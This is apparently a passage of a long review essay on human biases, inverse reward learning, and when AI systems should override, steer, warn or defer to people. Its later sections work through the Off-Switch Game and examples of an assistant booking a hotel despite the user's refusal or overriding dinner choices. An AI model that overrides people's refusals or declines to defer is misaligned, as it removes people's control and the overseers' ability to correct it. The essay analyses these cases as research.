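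When 113 students did the experiment for five times the money, the mirrors produced 82% of the fourfold pattern and 54% of the loss aversion. The remaining loss aversion could be a real dislike of losing, or it could be extra confusion, because earlier experiments by other researchers found that people make some mistakes more often when a problem involves risk.

### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

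Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of participants made errors on the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. These people also violated dominance five to ten times as often as people in previous studies. The other 25% mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, adds that dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated the patterns for lotteries.

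In a revised version of the comment, the critics argue that confusion alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose 30% of people answer at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50, and everyone else answers correctly. The average valuation of a mirror worth $2.50 is then 0.7 × 2.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $5.50. For a mirror worth $22.50, it is 0.7 × 22.50 + 0.3 × 12.50 = $19.50. People seem to overvalue the first mirror and undervalue the second, although nobody has a tendency to do either. If the same people are also confused about lotteries, errors in valuing mirrors and lotteries will be correlated.

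Oprea replied that the results hold for average valuations and that the correlation remains among participants who made no errors on the questions. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denied having rejected prospect theory, which has always described behaviour and left open what causes it. In *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, Sohn (2025) separately questioned whether the experiment's way of asking for valuations gives people a clear enough reason to state their true ones.

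The comment makes the strong version of Oprea's claim hard to accept. If people who understood the task valued mirrors correctly but still valued lotteries in the usual pattern, complexity can't be the whole explanation. But the 25% who made no errors may be unusually careful. Haste could make someone both misread the instructions and value a lottery badly. If so, excluding everyone who made an error also excludes the people Oprea's explanation fits best.

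### What this means for reading risky choices

If Oprea is right, an observer has good reason to correct for probability weighting and loss aversion before inferring what people want. The woman who refused a coin flip between winning $150 and losing $100 may have been avoiding an awkward calculation. It would then be a mistake to build an AI system that treats her loss aversion as one of her values, since it would protect her from losses she doesn't especially mind.

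If the critics are right, a person who understands the bet and still refuses it is responding to the risk. Understanding the bet doesn't prove that she is rational, because she may still give the odds the wrong weight by the expected utility standard. But an observer can't attribute her refusal to confusion, and has to argue that her response to risk is itself a mistake.

On both accounts, if someone doesn't know how a lottery pays out, her valuation of it is poor evidence of what she wants. Mill's standard gives the same result, because she lacks a relevant fact. The two sides disagree about how many people misunderstand lotteries in this way.

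An observer could ask a particular person to value both the lottery and its mirror. Suppose she values the 90% lottery at $19 and its mirror at $21. The mirror is worth $22.50 and carries no risk, yet she undervalues it by $1.50. She undervalues the lottery by a further $2, which might be caution. Some of that $2 could also be error, because risk can make a problem harder, so it is an upper estimate of her caution if we assume that the errors add up.

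### The same payoff in two descriptions

Economists have turned this kind of comparison into a measure of how well people decide. In slides on an early version, Ambuehl (2016) distinguishes a simple description, which names what a person cares about, from a complex one, which names something that leads to it. The less her choices differ between the two descriptions, the more competent she is by this measure.

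Suppose a savings account holding $100 earns 5% a year, so that after 30 years it will contain 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about $432. A woman would give up $60 today for a promise of $432 in 30 years, but only $35 for the account, because she forgets that interest earns interest and expects the account to reach only $250. The $25 difference measures her error. If the account cost $45, she would turn it down and miss something worth $15 more to her than its price. An observer can work this out from how she values the payoff when she can see what it is, without knowing how patient she ought to be.

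*Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2022) used this method to compare two courses in financial education, only one of which included practice and feedback. Both courses improved scores on a test of financial literacy and moved people's decisions in the same direction by similar amounts, so they were equally good by the usual measures. But only the course with practice and feedback reduced the average error.

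A course can change what people do without helping them understand it. In an earlier presentation, Bernheim (2015) lists exhortation, social pressure and deference to authority as ways this might happen. Suppose a lecture in praise of saving makes everyone value the account $25 more. The woman above now values it correctly, but someone who already valued it correctly will now pay $25 too much. An economist who counted only the increase in saving would call both changes improvements.

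The measure avoids a weakness of the revision experiments, because nobody has to endorse a rule or admit an error. It assumes that what a person chooses under the simple description shows what they want. This assumption is normative, but it is easy to accept when the complex description hides a fact. Oprea's mirrors fit the method well, since "$22.50" is all a person needs to know about 90 full boxes and ten empty ones.

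Allais's choices don't fit it, because the list of percentages and the table of tickets are both accurate and complete. A person who chooses A and D from the list, then A and C from the table, is affected by the description. Savage would say that the table helped her see the choice clearly, and Allais could answer that it led her to ignore the certainty of A.

### Four choices and two verdicts

These experimenters have studied Allais's pattern far more than the other violations an observer is likely to meet. The closest evidence on reversals caused by temptation concerns the rule that delaying two rewards by the same amount should not change which one a person prefers. Experimenters at Osnabrück tested arguments for and against this rule and got results similar to those for Savage's principle, but these results don't show what a tempted person thinks once the temptation has passed.

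The table's example of a probability fallacy is a woman who bets on tails because she thinks a run of heads is due to end. Under the competence standard, her false belief puts her in the same position as the man on the unsafe bridge. The closest evidence on how people respond when such errors are corrected concerns the dominance rule, which also involves reasoning about chances.

| Choice | By expected utility | By competence | Do choosers endorse the correction? |
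|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the certain million, then the 10% chance of $5 million | At least one of the two is a mistake | Both stand if she understands the odds | Divided. People revised 55% of 22 violations of the closest rule, but arguments in Osnabrück moved as many people away from consistency as towards it |
| Planning to eat salad, then buying a donut | The plan or the purchase is a mistake | Both stand unless temptation stopped her reflecting | Some do, such as smokers who try to quit. Arguments for consistency over time had mixed effects |
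| Keeping whichever pension fund the form has ticked | A mistake, unless the tick tells her something about the funds | Stands if she knows the relevant facts about both funds | Unknown. None of these revision experiments tested it |
| Betting on tails because heads has come up three times | A mistake | Correct the belief, then let her choose | No direct test. For dominance, 90% wanted to follow the rule, but people revised only 29% of violations |

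## Whether a system can model or learn human biases well enough

After choosing a standard of rationality, an observer who wants to correct for people's biases needs a model of how they fall short of it. That model will never be exact. If small errors in it can lead to badly wrong conclusions about what people want, it may be safer to keep treating every mistake people make as random noise.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the danger of assuming the wrong bias with the example of a graduate student. She starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who blamed hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a system acting on that conclusion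 could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared a range of biases by writing each one as a change to the same calculation. This calculation, the Bellman update, works out how good it is to be in a given state s:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,V_{\text{old}}(s')\,\big]$$

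For each action a, the planner adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of each state s′ that could follow, then averages these totals, weighted by the probability of reaching each s′. The value of state s is the highest average across actions. By repeating this update from rough initial values, the planner gradually takes account of rewards further in the future.

| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
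|---|---|---|
| Picking the best action | Better actions only get more weight | Random error, as in the Boltzmann model |
| Probabilities | Raise each to a power n above 1, then rescale | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities | Give good outcomes extra weight | Optimism |
| Rewards | Count losses more heavily than gains | Loss aversion |
| Adding present and future reward | Look for the highest single reward instead | Neglect of how long an experience lasts |
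| Looking ahead | Lower γ, or stop after a few updates | Myopia |

For example, if a step succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise ends in a slip, a person with n = 2 expects it to succeed 94% of the time (0.64/(0.64 + 0.04)), so she will walk closer to a cliff than she should.

### How a bias can reveal more than good judgement

Chan and colleagues simulated the people in their experiments because nobody knows the true reward function of a real person. To record one, researchers would have to rely on what the person said or did, which would already require a theory of that person's biases. The main experiment used 20 randomly generated worlds with 64 possible reward functions each. The observer knew exactly which bias each simulated person had and how strong it was.

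After 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which a person's behaviour revealed more about the rewards than perfectly rational behaviour did. To see why, suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth 1, 2 or 3. A perfectly rational person always takes the second option, so her choices don't show how much it is worth. A person who follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. An observer who knows β can work out the value from how often she takes it.

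Alice's walk towards the cafe gave the observer extra information in the same way. Because she set out for the cafe and then gave in to the donuts, the observer could infer that the cafe's value was between 15 and 20. If she had been consistent, she would have gone straight to one or the other and revealed only which she preferred.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and they varied how much weight she gave to speed across four values. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever the weight. When she planned only three or five steps ahead and the weight was high enough, she swerved off the road to overtake.

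The researchers scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true weight. An observer that gives four weights equal probability scores ln 4, or 1.386. Watching the seven-step driver lowered this only to 1.383, while watching the three-step driver lowered it to 0.690, about as much as narrowing four possibilities to two. The observer could learn more from the short-sighted driver, but only if it knew how far ahead she planned.

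### What a wrong model costs

An observer who wrongly treated these people as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than one who ignored their behaviour. In one small world, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The observer concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. If an observer starts with even odds between two hypotheses and the evidence makes them 99% sure of the wrong one, their log loss rises from 0.69 (ln 2) to 4.6 (ln 100).

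A rough model of the right bias was often enough to avoid this. Observers who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did better than those who assumed only noise. The same was true of observers who thought a person underweighted later rewards when she in fact ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This partly answers the worry about wrong models, but both errors are mild. Blaming the graduate student's lost sleep on hyperbolic discounting is a more serious error because it gets the kind of bias wrong.

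### Learning how a person plans

An observer who doesn't know which biases to expect could try to learn them. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and produces a course of action. Once the network imitated a person well, they worked backwards through it to find the rewards that best explained her behaviour on other maps.

They first assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the anti-rational explanation, so they added one of two assumptions. One was that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some tasks and can learn her planning from those. The other was that she plans nearly perfectly. In that version, they trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted its planning and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

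They tested both methods on simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One person planned perfectly, and five had a bias such as myopia or overconfidence. Six more were copies of these people with random errors added. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system earned by acting on the inferred rewards, averaged over each group.

| Observer's method | Without random errors | With random errors | All twelve |
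|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann errors | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network that learns from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network that starts from near-perfect planning, then learns | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network that learns with no starting point | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% | 72% |

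On average, learning the planner beat assuming one. But for all six people who made no random errors, the exact calculation beat both successful learning methods, even though five of the six had a bias that it ignored. The network's imprecision reduced performance more than the biases did. Ignoring random errors reduced it far more. When a person made only random errors, a system that assumed perfect planning got 8.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 91% for one that assumed Boltzmann errors.

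Shah and colleagues suggest a reason why ignoring bias did so little harm. Many of the biased people still ended up at the best square, and a system that knows where that square is can go there. If the donut eater prefers salad, she ends up at the wrong food on eight evenings out of ten, so ignoring her bias would do more harm.

The network with no starting point is a practical example of the impossibility theorem. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, more than any other method, but acting on its inferred rewards earned almost nothing. The exact calculation predicted only 26% of the planner's moves but earned 98% of the reward. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's prediction score. Even so, a developer who chose a method by how well it predicted behaviour would have ended up with the one that was worst at inferring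 what the planner wanted.

### Does a nearly right model give a nearly right answer?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a general guarantee that small errors in the model of a person cause only small errors in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two match and grows as the model assigns lower probability to what the person does.

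Hong and colleagues first show that, in general, a nearly accurate model of how a person chooses doesn't guarantee nearly accurate inferences about what she wants. Suppose people choose numbers between 0 and 1, and one person likes low numbers but has a quirk that makes her a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number extremely close to 0.9. If the interval around 0.9 is narrow enough, she still almost never picks a number in it, so the model describes her almost perfectly. But an observer who uses the model and sees her make only one choice, 0.9, will wrongly infer that she likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues prove that whenever actions vary continuously, someone could have a quirk like this at exactly the points the observer happened to see, though they think this is unlikely.

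Their second result rules such people out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a higher reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more popular again. If one set of reward numbers fits the data best, then on average

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

θ* stands for the person's true reward numbers, θ̂ for the observer's estimate, and c for how strongly the condition holds. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04. Improving the model reduces the divergence, and this bound falls in proportion.

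The guarantee can be too loose to help. For myopia, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 50. By comparison, a model that gives a 1% chance to something a person always does has a divergence of only 4.6.

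The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. They used simulated mazes and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. When the model was only slightly wrong, so was the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. An observer who assumed they were skilled pilots could mistake the crash site for their target.

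The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and mixed the network's behaviour with that of a near-perfect pilot. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as its model included more of the human behaviour. This is encouraging, but the test was small, with ten people playing one game, and the experimenters had chosen the pad's position themselves.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

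Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors leave the observer's conclusions intact. They considered an observer who wants only to identify the best plan for the person, and one who wants to rank all possible plans as the person's rewards do.

For the first aim, the Boltzmann model identifies a person's best plan whatever pattern her errors follow, provided that in each situation she takes every available action some of the time and the best one most often. This condition fails for the employee who slightly prefers fund B but keeps fund A 77% of the time when the form has already ticked it. It also fails for the donut eater if she prefers salad, because she usually buys a donut when she passes the shop.

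For the second aim, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β, and a related model, maximum causal entropy, tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness. The assumption of perfect planning tolerates no error for either aim, and even when the assumption is true, it can't recover the full ranking. None of the three models tolerates an error about how the person discounts the future or how her actions change the world.

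*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how far off an observer who fails to recover the ranking exactly can be. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of plans, to 1, for the opposite ranking. With any error in the discount factor, however small, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of an error about how actions change the world.

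The trouble comes from bonuses and penalties that cancel out at the discount factor the observer assumes, but not at the real one. Suppose an observer thinks a woman's discount factor is 0.91. A bonus of 910 for entering a cafe would cancel a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later, since 0.91 × 1,000 = 910. The observer could add both to her reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. But if her real factor is 0.9, the penalty counts for only 900 when she enters, so each visit appears to gain her 10. If her dinner is worth 1, this false gain is ten times as large. Larger bonuses and penalties could make it arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors were.

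Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards when the observed behaviour is slightly off. For example, at β = 1, a woman who values donuts 0.004 more than salad chooses them 50.1% of the time, and a woman with the opposite preference chooses them 49.9% of the time, so a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking.

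If we confused these two women, either would lose only 0.004 per dinner. The scale doesn't show how small this loss is because it ignores how much a person cares. But a woman with β = 0.001 who values donuts 4 more than salad also chooses donuts 50.1% of the time, and getting her preference backwards would matter a good deal.

Skalse and Abate make two fair objections to Hong and colleagues' bound. It assumes that a single reward function fits best, which is seldom true, and it measures error by squared distance. Two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank all plans in opposite orders if all their values are small.

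The two teams disagree less than they seem to, though, because they studied different observers. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate allowed almost any reward function, including one with a bonus of 910 for entering a cafe. They accept that some of their results might not apply to an observer who could rule out such functions without ruling out the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both this sensitivity to errors in the model and the ambiguity that remains when the model is right.

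An imperfect model of people's biases is often good enough, but only for an observer who already knows roughly what those people care about.

### Letting a language model judge the raters

Almost all of this work used small simulated worlds. More recent researchers have tried to correct for bias in the comparisons that developers use to train language models. Horter and colleagues ask one language model to estimate the probability D that the answer a rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β separately for each comparison:

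$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

θ is a threshold, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. When training starts and the two answers have equal rewards, a comparison's effect on training is proportional to its β. Three biased comparisons at 0.05 then have less combined effect than one sound comparison at 0.95. The method gives biased choices little weight but doesn't reverse them.

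The first dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The second has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, a correct one and one that a biased person would give. They generated the labels themselves, without human raters, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

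| Training | Correct answers, large dataset | Correct answers, small dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | About 2% | 9–10% |
| β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the model answered 42.4% of the questions in the large dataset correctly. A fixed β did so badly because it only changes the scale of the rewards, and the biased answer had three votes out of four. The adjusted β improved on the untrained model by 25 points. On the small dataset it improved by 8 points, which could easily be chance because the test had only 21 questions.

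Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β whenever a question seemed likely to provoke a bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. This eliminated the benefit because it also gave less weight to raters who had avoided the bias, and a correct answer to a tricky question is especially useful evidence.

The method depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Where the judge picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For four biases, the judge did little better than guessing, and accuracy rose by at most a point. On the large dataset, the researchers used 20 questions with known answers for each bias to check whether the judge's scores were backwards, and reversed them if so. They also used known answers to help choose k and θ.

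Textbook answers served as the truth throughout. This is easy to accept when the question is whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, because every woman in the second group is also in the first. It is harder to accept for sunk costs. Suppose a rater prefers advice that tells a student to finish a dull course because the student has already paid for it. Under the expected utility standard, unrecoverable money should not count. Under the competence standard, a student who understands this may still decide to finish. A judge that marked the rater's choice as biased would apply the expected utility standard to someone who may accept the other one.

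Horter and colleagues recognise the risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Those experiments mostly measured people against the same textbook answers. When other experimenters asked people about choices that departed from those answers, many stood by their choices.

### Could a language model stand in for a theory of bias?

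A language model has learned from a great deal of writing about how people behave, so a developer might use one to predict a person's choices instead of listing her biases. But a model that recognises the gambler's fallacy in a textbook question may still misjudge how many people commit it. Horter and colleagues tested only recognition. The judge on their large dataset, a small open model from 2023, picked out the biased answer 82% of the time. The much stronger GPT-5.2, which judged the small dataset, did so 98% of the time, although the questions were different.

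Overestimating how rational people are would cause the same errors as assuming Boltzmann rationality. Suppose 90% of employees keep whichever fund the form has ticked, but a language model predicts that only 55% would do so when the funds are equally good. A system that relied on this prediction would treat the 35-point gap as evidence that employees like the ticked fund. A developer could detect this error by comparing the model's predictions with real employees' choices, without first deciding whether keeping the ticked fund is a mistake.

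Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, model a narrower failing, inattention, and then question the person about it. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. She keeps it well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it passes to people. Instead of one β for everything she does, the robot uses a separate β for each feature of the task:

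$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)}}{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)} + e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(B)}}$$

Here φ_l measures a feature of a route, such as its distance from people, and w_l is how much she cares about that feature. If β_l is zero, the feature has no effect on her choice, however much she cares about it.

The robot looks through her demonstrations for features she handled inconsistently, and a language model filters out the ones that don't matter for the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop but starts afresh on the distance from people. It then asks her to compare two routes that differ in that distance, and tells her which feature to think about. In simulations, starting afresh on the neglected features improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, starting afresh and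 telling people which feature to think about both helped.

The questions make this approach less dependent on the robot's first guess. If she handles distance inconsistently because she doesn't care about it, her answers can show that. But the researchers treat her answers as the truth because they assume she judges best when she attends to the feature the robot names. Being asked to think about the distance from people may lead her to give it more weight than she ordinarily would.

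### Where the benchmark enters

Several of these findings concern only behaviour, so they don't require a standard of rationality. Researchers can check how accurately a network predicts someone's moves, or a language model predicts someone's choices, without deciding what that person wants. Shah and colleagues' mazes show why accurate predictions are not enough to infer what someone wants.

In every case where the inference succeeded, the researchers already knew what counted as success. Chan and colleagues gave each simulated person a reward function and called her irrational if her planning earned less of that reward than it could have. Shah and colleagues did the same, and one of their two methods also needs tasks with known rewards when developers use it. The supervised method Schwarzer and colleagues proposed in 2025 has the same requirement. Hong and colleagues knew where the landing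 pad was, and Horter and colleagues had an answer key.

Skalse and Abate's theorems hold whatever the person's true rewards are, so no one needs to know those rewards to use the theorems. The theorems still depend on a view of rationality, because they define an inferred reward function as accurate when it gives plans the same ranking by expected discounted reward as the true function does. A defender of the competence standard may deny that a person needs any such ranking.

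Two developers might each train a network to predict what the donut eater wants. One might label the training examples with what similar people said the next morning, and the other with what they ordered when they passed the shop. Each network could reproduce its own labels 90% of the time on new people, yet the first might recommend salad for her and the second donuts. The developers couldn't tell from those scores which of them had chosen the right labels.

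## What a system should do when it takes a choice to be a mistake

Suppose the donut eater's system learned from the first developer's labels, so it predicts that she really wants salad. On her way home, she tells it to order a donut. Whichever standard of rationality we use to judge whether her order is a mistake, we still have to decide what the system may do about it.

### Four ways to respond

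The system could override her and order the salad. It could steer her, for instance by listing salad first and requiring an extra tap to reach the donuts. It could warn or ask her, perhaps by mentioning that she regretted the last three donuts. Or it could comply and order the donut.

| Benchmark | Override | Steer | Warn or ask | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational apart from random error and limited thinking | Only for an obvious slip, such as an order for 100 donuts | If it saves her effort | When the order is unlike her usual ones | Otherwise |
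| Expected utility | If the expected benefit to her is large enough | Towards her corrected preference | Yes | If correcting her would do more harm than good |
| Competence | Only if she can't reflect, or lacks a crucial fact and there is no time to tell her | Not to discourage a choice that is hers to make | Yes, even uninvited | Yes, once she knows the facts |
| No underlying preference | Only for plain errors, such as paying more for the same thing | No direction is correct, though every menu has some order | Yes, to help her make up her mind | Yes |

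Only the competence standard began as an answer to who decides. The other standards need an extra premise to answer it. Expected utility, for example, defines a mistake, but it justifies overriding a choice only if we add that a system should do whatever serves the person best. Thaler and Sunstein instead add that people must keep all their options, so they accept only steering people's choices, while Conly accepts bans.

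Every row allows the system to warn or ask at least some of the time. But she may stop reading the warnings if she gets too many, and the system can't always reach her.

### When overriding pays

Let p be the probability that her choice is a mistake, g what she gains if the system rightly corrects it, and l what she loses if the system overrules a sound choice. Overriding does better on average than complying only if

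$$p\,g \;>\; (1-p)\,l \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p \;>\; \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Suppose a system can override a person's choice of dinner. Overriding a mistake makes her better off by 2, while overriding a choice that was right makes her worse off by 6, because she gets a dinner she doesn't want and resents losing the decision. The system should then override her only if it is more than 75% sure that she is making a mistake. If she also resents correct interventions, the gain from them is smaller and the threshold is higher.

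The system's estimate of p comes from its model of her biases. Suppose 20% of her donut orders are mistakes and the system flags 90% of those. Its developers believe it also flags 5% of her sound orders. If they are right, out of 1,000 orders it would flag 180 mistaken ones and 40 sound ones, so p for a flagged order would be 180/220, or 82%. Overriding would then gain her about 0.55 per flagged order.

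But suppose the developers built the system to treat every craving as a bias, and it actually flags 30% of her sound orders. It then flags 180 mistaken orders and 240 sound ones, so the true p is 43%, and each override leaves her about 2.6 worse off on average. To discover the error, the developers would need a benchmark of orders they already knew to be sound.

The rule also tends to select the system's worst errors, because the system intervenes where its estimate of p is highest, and many of those estimates will be too high.

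On Riley's reading of Mill, the system may not override her choice, whatever the value of p, even if it is certain, because her right to choose covers foolish choices. On Turner's reading, a system that judged better than she does could choose her dinners for her. If p is inflated, she gets some unnecessary warnings under Riley's reading, but under Turner's she could lose control of her dinners to a system that chooses worse than she does.

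### Would an uncertain system ask first?

If a system is unsure what a person wants, it has a reason to let her decide, because her decision is evidence of what she wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this in 2017 with a model called the Off-Switch Game. The system can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person approve or reject it. If she approves exactly the actions that benefit her, proposing is never worse for the system than acting or doing nothing. Designers might hope that this makes a rule about overriding unnecessary.

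*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains the result with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. If she rejects the hotel, the value is 0, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

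A more confident assistant gains less by asking. If it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

These figures assume that her answer is always right. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017, as Neth reports, that AI systems should not always defer to people who behave irrationally. Neth's example shows how little error it takes to change the result. Suppose there is a probability ε that her answer is the opposite of what would benefit her, because the assistant mishears or she deceives herself. Asking is then worth

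$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Above that, the assistant does better by its own estimate if it books without asking.

The assistant could still take her answer into account, but the answer might not change what it does. At ε = 2%, if she says no, there is a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. By the override rule, p × g is 0.16 × 45, or about 7, while (1 − p) × l is 0.84 × 5, or about 4, so the assistant would book the hotel even though she refused it and is probably right.

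Neth also questions whether a system would always have a reason to find out what a person prefers. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to a system that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, so no real system can be certain that it will do this. A system that gave extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows, might turn down information because it could be misleading.

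The Off-Switch Game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences correctly in advance. But if the person's answers can mislead the system, whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which Neth presumes are just as hard to get right. A model of human error therefore weakens the case for deference. Designers could try to make a system ignore the possibility that people mislead it, but Neth replies that it would then do badly at tasks that require an accurate picture of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

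Neth shows that an uncertain system may fail to defer, but doesn't show how often this would happen. Designers could also forbid the system to act after a refusal. By the assistant's estimate, this rule would leave the woman worse off by about 0.3 per booking if 2% of her answers were misleading, and by 3.6 if 10% were. If the assistant has overestimated how much she likes expensive hotels, the loss is smaller, or the rule may even benefit her by preventing bad bookings. The case for such a rule is even stronger when the action is irreversible, as in another of Russell's examples, where a system's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange.

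### Proposals that people can judge

Asking works only if the person can evaluate what the system proposes. A programmer might reject a large rewrite of her code because it would take all afternoon to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model this with a variant of the formula for choosing as well as limits allow. The probability that a user accepts a proposal is

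$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]}}$$

Here ΔV is how much better the proposal is for her than what she has, d is how far the proposal is from what she has, and g(d) is the burden of checking it. ρ measures how much that burden matters to her, and κ measures how decisively she responds.

Suppose a proposal's value to her equals its distance, its burden equals the distance squared, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. She accepts a proposal at distance 1 about 62% of the time, one at distance 2 half the time, and one at distance 3 only 18% of the time, although the last is worth the most to her. An observer using the ordinary Boltzmann model would conclude that she disliked the proposal at distance 3.

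The system can also learn from a refusal. Zhu and colleagues prove that the proposals most informative about ρ are ones the user will probably reject. With the numbers above, the system learns about three times as much about ρ from her response at distance 3 as from her response at distance 2. It learns little from proposing a tiny change, because her response hardly depends on ρ, or an enormous one, because she would almost certainly reject it.

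One experiment tested a system that plans two proposals ahead and considers what it would learn from each answer. Simulated users had to reach a preferred destination, unknown to the system, within five proposals. When proposals were hard to check, 51.5% of users got there, compared with 21.5% under the best rival method and 99% under a system that already knew everything about them. When checking was easier, the new method did no better than simpler ones. The simulated users followed the response formula that the system assumed, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with people.

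In this model, the user always makes the final decision, because a refusal leaves everything as it was. That fits the competence standard well, since a user who couldn't follow a proposal had no real chance to judge it. But a system could also use small proposals to steer her, leading her through ten easy steps to a result she would have refused if she had seen it at the start.

### Preserving power without guessing goals

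Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid asking what a person really wants. For every goal she might have, their system estimates how likely she would be to reach it if she had that goal, with a discount for delay. If C_g is this figure for goal g, her power is

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Squaring makes options she can rely on count for more than options that depend on luck. Suppose she has four possible dinners and can be sure of getting whichever she wants. Ignoring delay, her power is log₂ 4 = 2. If the system orders salad whatever she says, her power falls to log₂ 1 = 0. If the system hides the other three dinners so deep in the menu that she finds the one she wants only half the time, her power is log₂(1 + 3 × 0.25), or about 0.8. Sugden's opportunity criterion doesn't settle whether a salad on the ninth page of results is still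 available, but this formula measures how much its position matters.

The formula can also favour steering. Suppose a smoker keeps cigarettes on her desk. She always succeeds if her goal is to smoke, but only 40% of the time if her goal is not to. The sum of the squares is 1 + 0.16 = 1.16. If the cigarettes are in a locked drawer down the hall, her success rates might be 90% and 80%, and the sum is 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45. Locking them away increases her power, and the system doesn't need to decide whether she wants to smoke.

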